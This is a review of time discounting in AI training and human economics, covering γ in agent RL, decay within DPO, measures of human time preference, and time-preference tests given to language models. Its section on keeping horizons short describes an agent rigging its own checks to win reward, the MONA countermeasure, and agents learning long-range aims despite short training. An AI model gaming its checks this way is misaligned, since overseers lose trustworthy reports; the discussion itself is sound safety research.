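An experiment could separate time from length by holding the number of turns and tokens fixed and changing the date a benefit arrives. The experiments below change γ instead.

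### Lower γ between turns

Liu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. Agents trained with lower γ finished in fewer turns on average, closer to the optimum, which the researchers put at log₂ 50, or about 5.6.

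If a correct guess earns 1 and nothing else earns anything, then at γ = 1 an agent that needs twelve guesses does as well as one that needs six. At γ = 0.9, the first guess gets credit of 0.59 in the six-guess game and 0.31 in the twelve-guess game. Liu and colleagues add that researchers whose algorithms can't use a lower γ have instead used a horizon cut-off, adjusting the maximum number of turns until their agents became efficient.

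Extra guesses are wasted in this game, so discounting can only help, but in most office work some of the extra turns are necessary. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. In a typical task, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms, and automatic checks test whether each alarm has the right setting. The researchers reran the checks after every turn and rewarded the agent for each additional check that passed, as well as for finishing the task. They trained models of three sizes, three times each, with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. The table shows the average share of 168 test tasks that the agents completed.

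| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points. The discounted runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the largest model, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. At the largest size, the discount lowered completion even more for a rival method that used the same rewards, from 74% with γ = 1 to 57% with γ = 0.95. At the smallest size, it made almost no difference to that method.

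Ma and colleagues call the cause a *length tax*. Adding a turn that changes nothing, such as reading the list of alarms before editing it, delays every later reward by one step. At γ = 0.95, this delay reduces the value earlier turns get from those rewards by 5%. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn was idle or a sensible precaution. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest one earned the highest average credit more than 90% of the time. When the researchers rescored the same attempts with γ = 1, it did so 5% to 16% of the time.

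Agents trained with the discount took fewer turns, and their success rates fell most on long tasks. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19% to 10%. On easy tasks, it went from 16 turns to 14, and its success rate fell from 95% to 89%. The researchers also tried discounting only where every attempt at a task had succeeded. This alone lowered the two larger models' results by more than 4 points each, so much of the damage came from discounting the cases that included failures.

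These losses are hard to generalise because γ affected only one of the two parts of an agent's credit for a turn. The other part compared whole attempts with each other, without discounting. With γ below 1, the two parts therefore trained the agent towards different goals, which may have caused some of the losses. An agent trained on a fully discounted objective might have lost less.

The billing repair resembles the hard tasks because someone has to look through the database before changing it. A discount per turn could therefore push an agent towards the patch, but only because the repair takes more turns. AppWorld's checks run when the agent acts, not when the alarm is due to ring, so an agent that sets the alarm for tomorrow earns as much as one that sets it for next December if both pass the same checks in the same number of turns.

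An experiment with much shorter tasks produced less clear results. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. Its average score on two test sets was 45.4% with γ = 0.5, 45.1% with 0.7, 46.9% with 0.9 and 46.2% with 1. They conclude that 0.9 best balances near and distant rewards.

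That conclusion rests on a gap of 0.7 points, and γ may not have caused it. The scores for γ = 1 are identical to those that Ding and colleagues report elsewhere for a version that also lacked partial rewards for promising failures. If the two are the same run, the comparison changed both the discount and the partial rewards. In their other comparison, adding the discount without the partial rewards lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%. With at most three turns, γ = 0.9 reduces the first turn's credit for a correct answer by no more than 19%, so a large effect would have been surprising.

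### Discounting by position in the reply

Discounting can also be applied within a single reply. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. It scores a reply by adding up how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to write each token. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the contribution of the token at position t by γ^t. At γ = 0.98, the value that worked best, a token about 34 places into the reply counts half as much as the first, and one 200 places in counts about 2% as much.

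They had noticed that ordinary DPO changes a model's early tokens far more than its late ones. Late tokens are also easier to predict because the earlier text narrows down what can follow, so training on them helps less. They trained three open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on freshly generated replies and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday instructions. Compared with ordinary DPO, the decay raised the length-adjusted win rate from 47.6% to 53.5% for Llama 3, from 53.4% to 59.7% for Gemma 2 and from 53.3% to 62.1% for Mistral NeMo. Setting γ slightly above 1, which gives late tokens more weight, made the models worse than ordinary DPO.

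Here γ is a training aid. In their theoretical analysis, Shao and colleagues evaluate the trained policy with γ = 1, so late tokens count in full. Training with a lower γ ignores some of the late reward but limits how much the policy's mistakes can add up. The best γ balances these two effects.

The decay depends on the order of the words, not the order of the events they describe. If a reply opens with the invoices that would go missing next month and ends with how to get through tonight, the text about next month gets more weight. The decay could still have an indirect effect if writers tend to put long-run warnings at the end, after the quick answer, because the method would then learn less from labellers' reactions to those warnings. A win rate on AlpacaEval 2 would not show whether this happens.

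### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

Some safety researchers would deliberately stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps. They worry that an agent trained on final results will discover multi-step strategies that earn reward in ways its overseers did not intend.

Suppose an agent first writes automatic checks for the billing job, then repairs the job, and finally receives a reward equal to the share of checks that pass. Thorough checks lead to an average reward of 0.8, and weak ones to a reward of 1. With γ = 1, training teaches the agent to write weak checks. Lowering γ to 0.95 doesn't help, because the rewards become 0.76 and 0.95, and weak checks still get the higher one. Only γ = 0 removes the incentive, but then the first step gets no reward.

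In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to fill that gap, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An overseer scores each proposed step by how useful it seems for the whole project, and the agent still gets no credit for what the step leads to later. If the overseer gives the thorough checks 0.9 and the feeble ones 0.3, the agent learns to write thorough ones. The result of the repair never counts towards the credit for the checks, so training doesn't reward the agent for rigging the checks to make the repair look good.

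In principle, this need not make the agent short-sighted. By Pitis's theorem, an agent with γ = 0 makes the best choices if its reward for each action equals that action's true long-run value. Under MONA, the overseer estimates this value, so how much performance is lost by setting γ = 0 depends on how good the estimate is. For example, suppose reading through old invoices before starting would raise the chance of a correct repair from 50% to 90%, but the overseer sees no point in it and gives the reading a 0.4 and an immediate start a 0.6. An agent trained on final results could discover the benefit by trial and error, but the MONA agent would learn to skip the invoices, however often that led to a failed repair.

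The overseer could study the failed repairs and change the scores. This works if the overseer comes to understand why the old invoices matter. But if the developer replaces the approval scores with the average results of past runs, weak checks will score well again and the original problem will return.

Ordinary RLHF on single replies already resembles MONA, with the reward model as the overseer. Dropping final results from training loses little there, because next month's billing run falls after the horizon cut-off. But the cut-off also means nothing in training corrects the reward model if it doesn't account for effects that far ahead. An overseer who understands databases might approve the repair because of the invoices it would save, but a reward model trained on quick comparisons may have learned only that people like short answers, and MONA would train the agent to match that preference.

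A short training horizon also doesn't guarantee an agent without long-term aims. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects arguments on this point, describes an agent that adds features to a company's software. After each feature, a human judge scores it on how many new users it seems likely to attract, and the episode ends. An agent that learns to forecast user numbers will score well, so training reinforces forecasting and choosing features for their long-run effect on growth. The agent thus learns to plan beyond the episode, even though it never receives reward from a later one. This helps a developer who wants advice that takes the long term into account, but it is a problem for one who relied on the short horizon to prevent long-range planning, especially if the agent's forecasts begin to differ from the judge's after training.

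The essay also describes selection outside the training algorithm. Developers train multiple versions of a model and keep the ones that do well, which can favour effects that no single training episode rewards. For example, if a company sets γ = 0 but keeps whichever assistant retains the most subscribers after six months, it selects for an outcome long after the last reward. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether selection among so few versions is strong enough to give a model long-term aims.

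## How economists measure time preference

Since the 1980s, economists have measured people's time preferences by offering them sums of money at different dates and inferring a discount function from their choices. Cohen and colleagues collected 222 publications that measured time preferences, and more than 60% used this approach. It directly measures a *required rate of return*, meaning how much extra a person demands for waiting. To convert that into a discount rate, a researcher has to know or assume how much the person enjoys extra money, the rates at which they could invest or borrow elsewhere, and whether they expect the later payment to arrive.

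### One answer and the curves that fit it

Suppose someone finds 100 now exactly as good as 130 in a year. If value is proportional to money, their discount factor is 100/130, or 0.77 per year, and their annual rate is 30% as a bank would quote it. The logarithmic definition gives 26%, but rates below follow the bank convention unless marked otherwise. A hyperbolic curve fits the same answer equally well. The usual formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after D days. Here k = 0.3/365, or 0.00082 per day.

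Asking about a second delay can distinguish the exponential form from the hyperbola. At five years, the exponential form predicts an indifference point of 100 × 1.3⁵, or about 371, and the hyperbola predicts 100 × (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 250. But if the person answers 250, the quasi-hyperbolic formula also fits both answers, with β = 0.91 and δ = 0.85 per year. Distinguishing it from the hyperbola takes a third delay, such as ten years, where the hyperbola predicts 400 and the quasi-hyperbolic form predicts about 566.

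People tend to demand more in total when a researcher splits an interval, so even a hyperbola that fits all three points perfectly might not describe a discount function. Cohen and colleagues call this *sub-additivity* and cite three experiments in which splitting an interval raised the total required return by 40% on average. For example, someone who asks for 250 in five years instead of 100 today might still ask for 30% more for each of the five years considered separately, which compounds to 371. No function of the delay from today fits all of those answers, so a careful study also includes pairs where both payments are in the future.

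### Price lists and Kirby's questionnaire

Few people can say offhand what sum in a year would be as good as $100 now, so most researchers give them choices instead. *Multiple Price List* (Science of Behavior Change, 2017) traces the basic design to Coller and Williams's *Eliciting Individual Discount Rates* (1999). A person chooses between $100 today and $100 + x tomorrow. Anyone who takes the $100 has a discount rate above x% per day, and anyone who waits has a rate of x% or less, again assuming that value is proportional to money.

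A *multiple price list* presents many such choices in order. The first row might offer 100 now or 115 in a year, and later rows might raise the delayed amount to 125, 135 and 145. The person above would take the 100 in the first two rows and the delayed amount after that, which puts their rate between 25% and 35%. Researchers commonly draw one row at random and pay what the participant chose in it, which gives participants a reason to answer every row honestly. Between 10% and 50% of participants in such experiments switch more than once, and no single discount rate is consistent with their answers.

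The amounts on a price list can affect the result. Tokarchuk and Gabriele (2010), in *Assessing elicitation task bias in time preference using experiments with artificial subjects*, ran price lists on simulated people and found that lists written in amounts of money produced apparent hyperbolic discounting. This could happen if, for example, a list runs from 100 to 150 whatever the delay and a bored participant always switches in the middle. That participant would demand 25% extra for either a month or a year, and so look much more impatient over short delays. Asking people to fill in the amount themselves avoids the list, but it tends to give lower required returns, so the two formats can't both be measuring the same fixed preference without error.

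Psychologists more often use Kirby's Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which has 27 fixed items. beezdiscounting's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, a guide to a scoring program, gives the example of $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Someone indifferent between the two has k = (55/54 − 1)/117, or about 0.00016. PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)* lists another item, $20 today or $55 in 7 days, for which indifference implies k = 0.25. Someone with k = 0.00082 would refuse to wait 117 days for an extra $1 but would wait a week for an extra $35. The other items cover the range between these two values of k. A scorer either finds the k most consistent with the 27 choices by hand or fits a logistic regression to them.

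The scoring method assumes hyperbolic discounting, so a clean estimate of k is not evidence that a person discounts that way. The questionnaire uses small, medium and large rewards, so researchers can also observe the *magnitude effect*, in which people require lower rates of return on larger sums. Cohen and colleagues call this one of the most robust findings in the field, although the standard model predicts the reverse. Scores are fairly stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 when the same people answer again weeks or a year later. But measures of this kind nearly always explain less than 5% of the variation in people's decisions about saving, health or schooling.

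### Curved utility

All the rates so far assume that 130 is 1.3 times as good as 100. If enjoyment grows with the square root of money instead, 130 is only 1.14 times as good, and the person who wants 130 in a year has a discount rate of about 14%. They ask for 30 more partly because each extra unit of money adds less enjoyment than the one before.

The size of this correction depends on how much else the person spends. With square-root utility, the rate is 25% if the payment comes on top of 100 of ordinary spending that day and 29% if it comes on top of 1,000, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range. A researcher who wants a discount rate must therefore choose a level of background spending as well as a utility curve.

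Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, used a separate task to measure the curvature of utility. They gave Danish adults price lists for delayed payments and lists of gambles, then estimated discounting and curvature together. A person with square-root utility and no background spending values an even chance of 100 or nothing at only 25. If someone values the gamble at 25, researchers can therefore infer that curve and apply it to the person's choices about delay. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, quote the Danish results as an annual discount rate of 25.1% assuming straight-line utility and 10.1% with the estimated curve.

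People's choices between gambles may not show how they value delayed money, since dislike of risk may have little to do with how much someone enjoys a guaranteed sum next month. Andreoni and Sprenger avoid gambles by using a *convex time budget*, in which a person divides 100 tokens between two dates instead of picking one. Each token was usually worth 20 cents at the later date and between 10 and 20 cents at the sooner one.

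Someone with linear utility puts every token on the date where it is worth more to them, while someone with concave utility spreads tokens across both dates because each extra dollar on a date adds less utility than the one before. If a later token is worth 10% more than a sooner one after discounting, a person with square-root utility chooses a later payment 21% larger than the sooner one. Economists estimate the curvature from how far people move their tokens when the exchange rate changes, and the discounting from how they respond to longer gaps between the dates. To test for present bias, they move the sooner date from today to one week or five weeks away while keeping the gap fixed.

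Ninety-seven students each made 45 such divisions. Together their choices implied an annual rate of 30%, utility close to a straight line, and β = 1.004, which means no present bias. The curvature of the students' utility in the token task was unrelated to their answers on gambles, which is a reason to distrust the Danish correction. But 36 of the students never split their tokens. For them the budget worked like an ordinary price list, and their choices are a large part of why average utility was close to a straight line.

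Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, found a way to cancel utility out. Suppose a person is indifferent between an extra $10 a week during weeks 1 to 30 and the same $10 a week during weeks 31 to 65. Write d for the discount weight of each week and u for the value of an extra $10. The indifference means

u × (d₁ + … + d₃₀) = u × (d₃₁ + … + d₆₅).

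The u on each side cancels, whatever its size, so the first 30 weeks carry the same total weight as the next 35.

Participants in the experiment first chose a week that split a single year into two equally attractive periods of payment, then split each half in the same way, and then the first and last quarters. A person who doesn't discount would split the year at 26 weeks. The 97 students whose answers the researchers kept split it at 24.5 weeks on average. Attema and colleagues used the full set of splits to calculate an annual discount rate of 35% with continuous compounding, equivalent to 42% with annual compounding. A conventional method that used 20 gambles to measure utility gave the same rate.

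The direct method measures discount rates coarsely. Participants could answer only in whole weeks, and near the middle of the year, moving the halfway point by one week changes the implied rate by about 15 percentage points. Whether the students' discount rates fell with delay depended on how the researchers rounded. The method also assumes *separability*, meaning that how much a payment matters in one week doesn't depend on payments in other weeks. One of two tests rejected separability, although 80 of the 97 students were within a week of the answer it predicts.

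### Work instead of money

People don't have to spend money on the day it arrives, so their choices between payments may be weak evidence of when they want to enjoy something. Choices about work at least partly avoid this problem, because a person who does an hour of tedious work today feels the tedium today. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) asked participants to divide tedious tasks between future weeks. When the first of those weeks arrived, some participants could divide the work again.

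The second decision identifies present bias, because β cancels in the first, when both weeks are in the future. Once the first week arrives, β applies only to the second week. With β = 0.9, work now counts for about 11% more relative to work next week than it did in the plan, so the person postpones some of it. Participants did tend to postpone work, and the estimates were β = 0.90 for work and 0.97 for money. *Working over Time* also reports that present bias in work predicted who would want to bind themselves to their earlier plan, which makes simple carelessness a less likely explanation for the postponement.

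An older experiment with food found a larger shift. Cohen and colleagues describe how Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week ahead, then unexpectedly let them choose again when it was time to eat. Unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate, rose from 51% of choices to 83%. This reversal is evidence against a constant discount rate, but the rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody measured how much more people valued the chocolate than the fruit.

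The usual way of paying participants may hide some of their present bias. If a random draw decides which of several choices counts, no single choice is certain to commit a participant to work today. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to count.

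### Interest rates, doubt and hard sums

Access to borrowing and saving creates a different problem for the money experiments. Suppose an impatient person can borrow at 10%. Offered 100 now or 130 in a year, they should take the 130, borrow 118 against it, and spend that today. On a price list, they should switch to the later payment at around 110, however impatient they are, because that is where the experiment's return matches the bank's rate. A very patient person who earns 5% on savings shouldn't accept less than 105 in a year instead of 100 now. Their choices then reflect the interest rates available to them rather than their time preference.

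Coller and Williams dealt with this by treating a person's answers as informative only when they fall between that person's saving and borrowing rates. Cubitt and Read later showed, as Cohen and colleagues discuss, that even those answers don't identify the discount rate, because someone can take a payment early to spread the spending over both dates.

It is unclear how much people really behave this way. In American survey data from 1972 to 1974, required returns rose by 35 percentage points as inflation and household finances changed, a rise that is hard to attribute to a change in character. In one experiment, participants could take a cheque at once or wait two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited over two weeks to cash it. But when Coller and Williams told some participants the interest rates their choices implied, those participants looked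 only slightly more patient. The assumption that people spend each payment when they get it also fitted the Danish data best.

Distrust of delayed payments can look like present bias. A perfectly patient person who thinks any later payment has a 10% chance of never arriving will want about 111 later to give up 100 today, whether the wait is a week or a year. A researcher would fit β = 0.9 and δ = 1 to these choices. If both payments are in the future, the doubt applies to both and the apparent bias disappears, just as real present bias would.

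Andreoni and Sprenger tried to remove such doubts. Every payment, including the earliest, went to a locked campus mailbox. Each student received two cheques whatever they chose, addressed both envelopes, and wrote the amount due inside each flap. They also got Andreoni's business card and a promise that a missing payment would be delivered by hand, and 97% said they trusted that the money would come. These precautions may be why the students showed no present bias. In a companion experiment, *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), Andreoni and Sprenger deliberately varied the risk and concluded that uncontrolled risk can make choices look present-biased. But the earliest cheque still took a few hours to arrive, so they could have missed a bias that applies only to cash received immediately.

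Together, these corrections change the estimated discount rate substantially. The table shows the annual rate implied under different assumptions when someone gives the same answer, that they would accept 130 in a year in place of 100 now.

| Utility | Other spending that day | Chance the later payment fails | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Any | 0 | 30% |
| Square root | 1,000 | 0 | 29% |
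| Square root | 100 | 0 | 25% |
| Straight line | Any | 10% | 17% |
| Square root | None | 0 | 14% |
| Square root | None | 10% | 3% |

Difficulty affects the shape of the discount curve as well as its level. Enke, Graeber and Oprea argue that much apparent hyperbolic discounting is a response to the difficulty of the problem, because their participants produced the same pattern when valuing shrunken payments with no delay. Shifting answers toward the middle of the range is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose someone discounts at a constant 30% a year but is unsure of the arithmetic, and reports a value halfway between the correct one and 50. They value 100 in a year at 63 instead of 77, which implies an annual rate of 58%. They value 100 in five years at 38 instead of 27, which implies an annual rate of 21%. A hyperbola would fit these answers much better than the person's real discount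 function does.

This argument is strong against curves fitted to money choices at several delays, but weaker against the evidence from snacks and postponed work. Choosing between fruit and chocolate involves no compounding, and a person who is merely confused should be about as confused a week ahead as on the day, so confusion wouldn't explain a consistent shift toward chocolate on the day.

### When the subject is a scoring model

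A reward model can't borrow against a promised benefit, has no savings or other spending that a payment would add to, and doesn't have to trust an experimenter. Nobody pays it for its answers, but evidence from humans suggests this doesn't matter, since Cohen and colleagues find little systematic difference between results with real and hypothetical payments.

Interest rates can still affect a reward model's scores through the labels used to train it. If a user asks whether to take 100 now or 130 in a year, and can borrow at 10%, "wait" is good financial advice however patient the user is. Labellers who know this will prefer that reply, and a researcher who fits a discount curve to the resulting scores will recover something close to a market rate. This is less of a problem for outcomes that people can't easily trade, such as an afternoon's work or a week of back pain.

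Doubt remains too, though it now concerns whether the database repair will work and not whether a cheque will arrive.

Curvature is perhaps the most serious remaining confound, because a reward model's score need not be proportional to the benefit a reply describes. If the score rises with the square root of the hours saved, a model with a discount rate of 14% could give the same score to 100 hours saved now and 130 saved in a year. A researcher who assumed the score was proportional to the hours saved would report a rate of 30%. Gambles are a doubtful way to measure the curvature, for the same reason as with people. The direct method would cancel out the curvature only if the score were the sum of the credit for each week's benefit, and a network trained on whole replies may not add up the credit that way.

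The two-date experiments don't mean the same thing for a reward model as for a person, because a fixed network gives the same text the same score whenever it is run. Researchers can change only the dates written in the prompt. If the model's scores reversed between "tonight or next week" and "in a year or a year and a week", they would still be present-biased, but the reversal would be a response to wording, whereas a person's can also come from hunger, tiredness or the temptation of an immediate reward.

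Networks have as much trouble with hard sums as people do, and a reward model's training data already contains labellers' mistakes. Enke, Graeber and Oprea's control is easy to apply to reward models because it depends on neither payment nor waiting. If a reward model's scores follow the same curve for immediate benefits that shrink by a stated percentage as for delayed benefits, the curve is not evidence of time preference.

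## Time-preference questionnaires given to language models

Since 2023, researchers have asked language models economists' questions about choosing between money now and money later. They tested policies, the finished models that write replies, not the reward models that helped train them. Some models appeared more patient than almost any person, while one chose $31 today over $620 next week. Newer models tend to be more patient than older ones, but much of the disagreement between results comes from how the researchers asked the questions.

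### From impatience to patience

The first results suggested that language models were impatient. Goli and Singh (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people, and Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) reached a similar conclusion about a wider set of models in *LLM Economicus?*. Those models are now several generations old.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked about each of the 240 combinations of sum and delay 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then found the annual interest rate that best matched all of a model's choices. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude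 3.5 Sonnet.

A reliability score from 0 to 1 measured how well the fitted rates described the models' choices, by comparing each model's choices with those of someone who followed its fitted rate exactly. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80. A model that always picked the first option would have scored about 0.5, because it would have chosen to wait half the time regardless of the sum. In another test, the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted applied, and the 15 models tested complied in 94% to 100% of cases, so they could do the arithmetic. Giving the user one of 36 different names made almost no difference to the fitted rates.

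It is less clear that the rates are time preferences, because they are close to ordinary interest rates and may reflect only sound financial advice. The fitting procedure also considered only rates from 0% to 20%, so it could not have produced the 30% that Andreoni and Sprenger found among students.

A single best-fitting rate also doesn't show the shape of the discount curve. *Utility Engineering*, which fitted a hyperbola to GPT-4o's choices, also compared other models. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size while the exponential fit got worse, though the main analysis left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve. The paper infers that larger models place considerable weight on future value, because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays. But a hyperbolic discounter can still give the future little weight. With k = 1 per month, a benefit five years away gets a weight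 of 1/61, or 1.6%. A hyperbolic fit also doesn't rule out that the choices reflect mere mistakes, as Enke and colleagues' undelayed problems showed.

A Federal Reserve paper, *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026) by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, infers discount factors from job-search choices rather than from explicit questions about delayed payments. Suppose a model can accept a permanent job at 80 a week or go a week without pay and then start one at 100 a week. Waiting is better only if its weekly discount factor is above 0.8. In a realistic search, though, the better offer might never come, and a model that assigns it a low probability makes the same choices as one with a low discount factor.

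### Kirby's questionnaire and a closer look

In the most detailed study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave Kirby's 27 questions to Claude, Gemini and two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. Qwen3-4B had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day, and the other three models each had a rate of 0.0016. In Kirby's original study, people without a drug addiction averaged 0.013, which is five to eight times the models' rates.

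For each of the 27 questions, the researchers then kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to narrow in on the amount at which each Qwen model switched from "now" to "later". Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018, which is higher than the human figure. Qwen3-8B had one on only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057.

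The table converts these results, and those of Fish and colleagues, into the payment in 30 days that would be as good as $100 now.

| Who answered, and how | Payment in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 16 models, choosing for a user | $100.31 to $100.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, Kirby's questionnaire | $104.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, Kirby's questionnaire | $107.50 |
| People without a drug addiction, Kirby's questionnaire | $139 |
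| Qwen3-4B, median switching point | $154 |
| Qwen3-8B, median switching point | $271 |

Andreoni and Sprenger's students, who discounted the future at 30% a year, would have wanted about $102. They were less patient than all 16 models in the first row and more patient than every model in the rest of the table. Saying that models are more patient than people is therefore only meaningful when both have answered the same questions.

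The gap between the questionnaire and the switching points for the same Qwen models is harder to explain. One possibility is that the models' choices depended mostly on the premium for waiting and little on the length of the wait. In Kirby's questionnaire, the smallest premiums come with the longest delays. A respondent who waited for any premium of 15% or more, whatever the delay, would take the immediate money on nine questions and wait on the other 18. The scoring method would give that respondent a k of about 0.0016, the same as Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini. Yet the respondent's switching points would imply a k of 0.021 when the wait was a week and 0.0009 when it was 160 days. A low score on the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that delay affects a model's choices.

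This rule can't explain all the results, because some switching points were far more extreme. Qwen3-4B's highest k was 0.657, at which a payment delayed by one week would have to be at least about 5.6 times the immediate sum to be chosen.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switching point as extreme present bias, meaning that the model chose "now" even when offered 20 times the sum later. That is unlikely to be right for all 19 of Qwen3-8B's missing points. Its questionnaire score implies that it chose to wait on roughly 18 of the original questions, so in many of the 19 cases it probably kept choosing "later" as the premium shrank to nothing, and this extreme patience would be counted as present bias. Under another prompt, it did choose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

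### Instructions, personas and written reasoning

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how much a prompt could change a model's time preference. They gave 12 models a price list of eight choices over a few weeks, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for only the number of the question at which the model would first switch to the later payment. They instructed the models to be future-oriented in some prompts and present-oriented in others, then measured the difference between the average discount factors under the two instructions. The list could record only factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the difference could be at most 0.33.

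Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before answering, came close to the maximum. Both also looked more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect on any of the 12 models. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied widely.

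Three of these studies tested GPT-4o. In *Utility Engineering* its choices follow a smooth curve, and in Fish and colleagues' test they fit an annual rate of 6.7% with a reliability of 0.87, but Mazyaki and colleagues compare its answers to those of a random number generator. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and they also set different tasks. The first two asked for one choice at a time, and Fish and colleagues also asked the model to think the decision through. Mazyaki and colleagues' price list required it to work through eight choices and reply with only a number. Random-looking answers to that task may reflect trouble with the format more than a lack of any stable preference.

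The list also cannot distinguish a model with a 5% annual discount rate from one with a 90% rate, because its most patient possible answer is a factor of 0.95, equivalent to requiring about $105 in four weeks in place of $100 now. That premium is around six times what the least patient of Fish and colleagues' models required.

Asking for written reasoning also changed the answers, but not in a consistent direction. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Qwen3-4B reason briefly before choosing, the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10, mostly because the model kept choosing the immediate money. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it gave "potential inflation" as a reason not to wait, though no plausible inflation could offset that premium in seven days. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number of switching points from 8 to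 12.

The smaller model seems to have been reproducing phrases from personal-finance writing, such as "liquidity" and "opportunity cost", without checking whether they applied. In some cases the reasoning didn't determine the answer. Playing a person in treatment for heroin addiction, the model chose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. It gave nearly identical arguments for taking the $47 whether the larger sum was $924 or $925, but answered "now" when it was $924 and "later" when it was $925.

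That persona tested whether a model can imitate a group with known preferences. Kirby's study found that people in treatment for heroin addiction had a k of about 0.025, roughly twice that of the comparison group. Without written reasoning, the persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the ratio in Kirby's study, but their k values stayed far below those of real patients. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, on the grounds that delaying gratification might help its recovery. Its answers apparently reflected what recovery literature recommends rather than how patients in the study behaved.

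These results suggest that a model's answer to a question about money may reflect what a financial adviser would recommend, what a typical person would do, or what a character in the prompt ought to do. Which of these it reflects may depend on whether the prompt gives the persona "35-year-old with a stable job" or tells the model to choose "for a user".

Steering a model toward an emotion can also disrupt its choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between a payment today and a larger one later, of about $25, $55 or $85. When the researchers steered models toward sadness, raising the premium for waiting no longer made several of them more likely to choose the later payment. No discount function can describe such choices, because every discount function makes a larger later payment more attractive.

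### Deadlines and option order

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger payment in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000), and most prompts told them to pick whatever gave the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is two years, the ten-year payment arrives too late to count, however patient the model is, so the deadline acts as a horizon cut-off rather than a discount.

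Each of 30 models received 960 prompts, which varied in the deadline, the size of the later payment, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

| Model | 1-year deadline | 2-year deadline | 5-year deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 96% |
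| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 88% |

The correct figure in the first three columns is 0%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that never produces separate reasoning, chose a payment that would arrive too late about half the time. With a two-year deadline, it chose the option listed first in every pair of prompts, so reversing the order always reversed its answer and the average was 50%. The size of the later payment made almost no difference. The original Qwen3-4B did worse overall, and its error rate rose as the deadline moved from one year to five.

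The leading commercial models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models just follow a rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", because the smaller ones' choices start to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time. But the later payment always came at ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same choices as that rule for every deadline between one and five years. Moving the later payment to, say, four years would show whether the models follow a fixed rule or understand the deadline.

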